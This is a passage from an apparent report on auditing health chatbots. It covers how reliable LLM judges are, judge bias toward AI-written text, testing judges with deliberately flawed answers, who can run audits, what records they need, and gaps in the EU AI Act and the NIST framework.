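The reported reliability of a judge depends heavily on the comparison. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. In another study, raw agreement of 80% corresponded to a kappa of 0.59. Omissions may be especially hard to judge. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which a model agreed with people about missing content 89% of the time, but treats it as an open question whether models can match clinicians' judgment of completeness.

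Judges can also favour certain writers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites evidence that models prefer their own writing, and that medical judges may prefer AI-written answers to human ones partly because of their length and style. The paper keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge, which separates the judge's bias from the answer's quality. The mental-health audit avoided the most direct form of this bias by never using a model to judge its own conversations.

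Before relying on a judge, the auditor can test it on answers with known faults. A program can make these from a correct explanation by deleting the 95 false positives, attaching the 80% to the wrong group, or moving the main figure to the end. The auditor can then measure the share of these faults that the judge catches and count the sound answers it rejects. Human raters should score the same set, because models that agree may all be missing the same faults.

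### Who could run an audit

The developer is best placed to audit live answers because it has the conversations, but it also has an interest in a good result. Outside researchers can run the paired questions through the public service. They can check real conversations only if the developer gives them access or users agree to share their own. A hospital that offers a chatbot to its patients could audit it, and the hospital's staff would know the local base rates.

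Anyone auditing a deployed chatbot needs the whole conversation, its date, the exact version of the model and the developer's hidden instructions to it. They also need any documents the chatbot retrieved and any code it ran, to tell whether a wrong figure came from a bad source or a bad calculation. The audit's records should include the event trees, each rater's original scores and the version of any model used as a judge. Health conversations are sensitive, so the auditor should remove names and other identifying details before raters see them.

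Current rules require little testing or auditing of this kind for a general chatbot. Li and colleagues cite the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, as reasons to test how models behave in everyday use. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, include keeping logs and monitoring a system after release. Medical device software can count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that happens to explain a test result may not. The NIST framework is voluntary. Neither the Act nor the framework appears to require a developer to show that laypeople understand a risk correctly after the model explains it. A hospital or insurer could require that evidence in its contract with the developer, along with a new audit after every major update.
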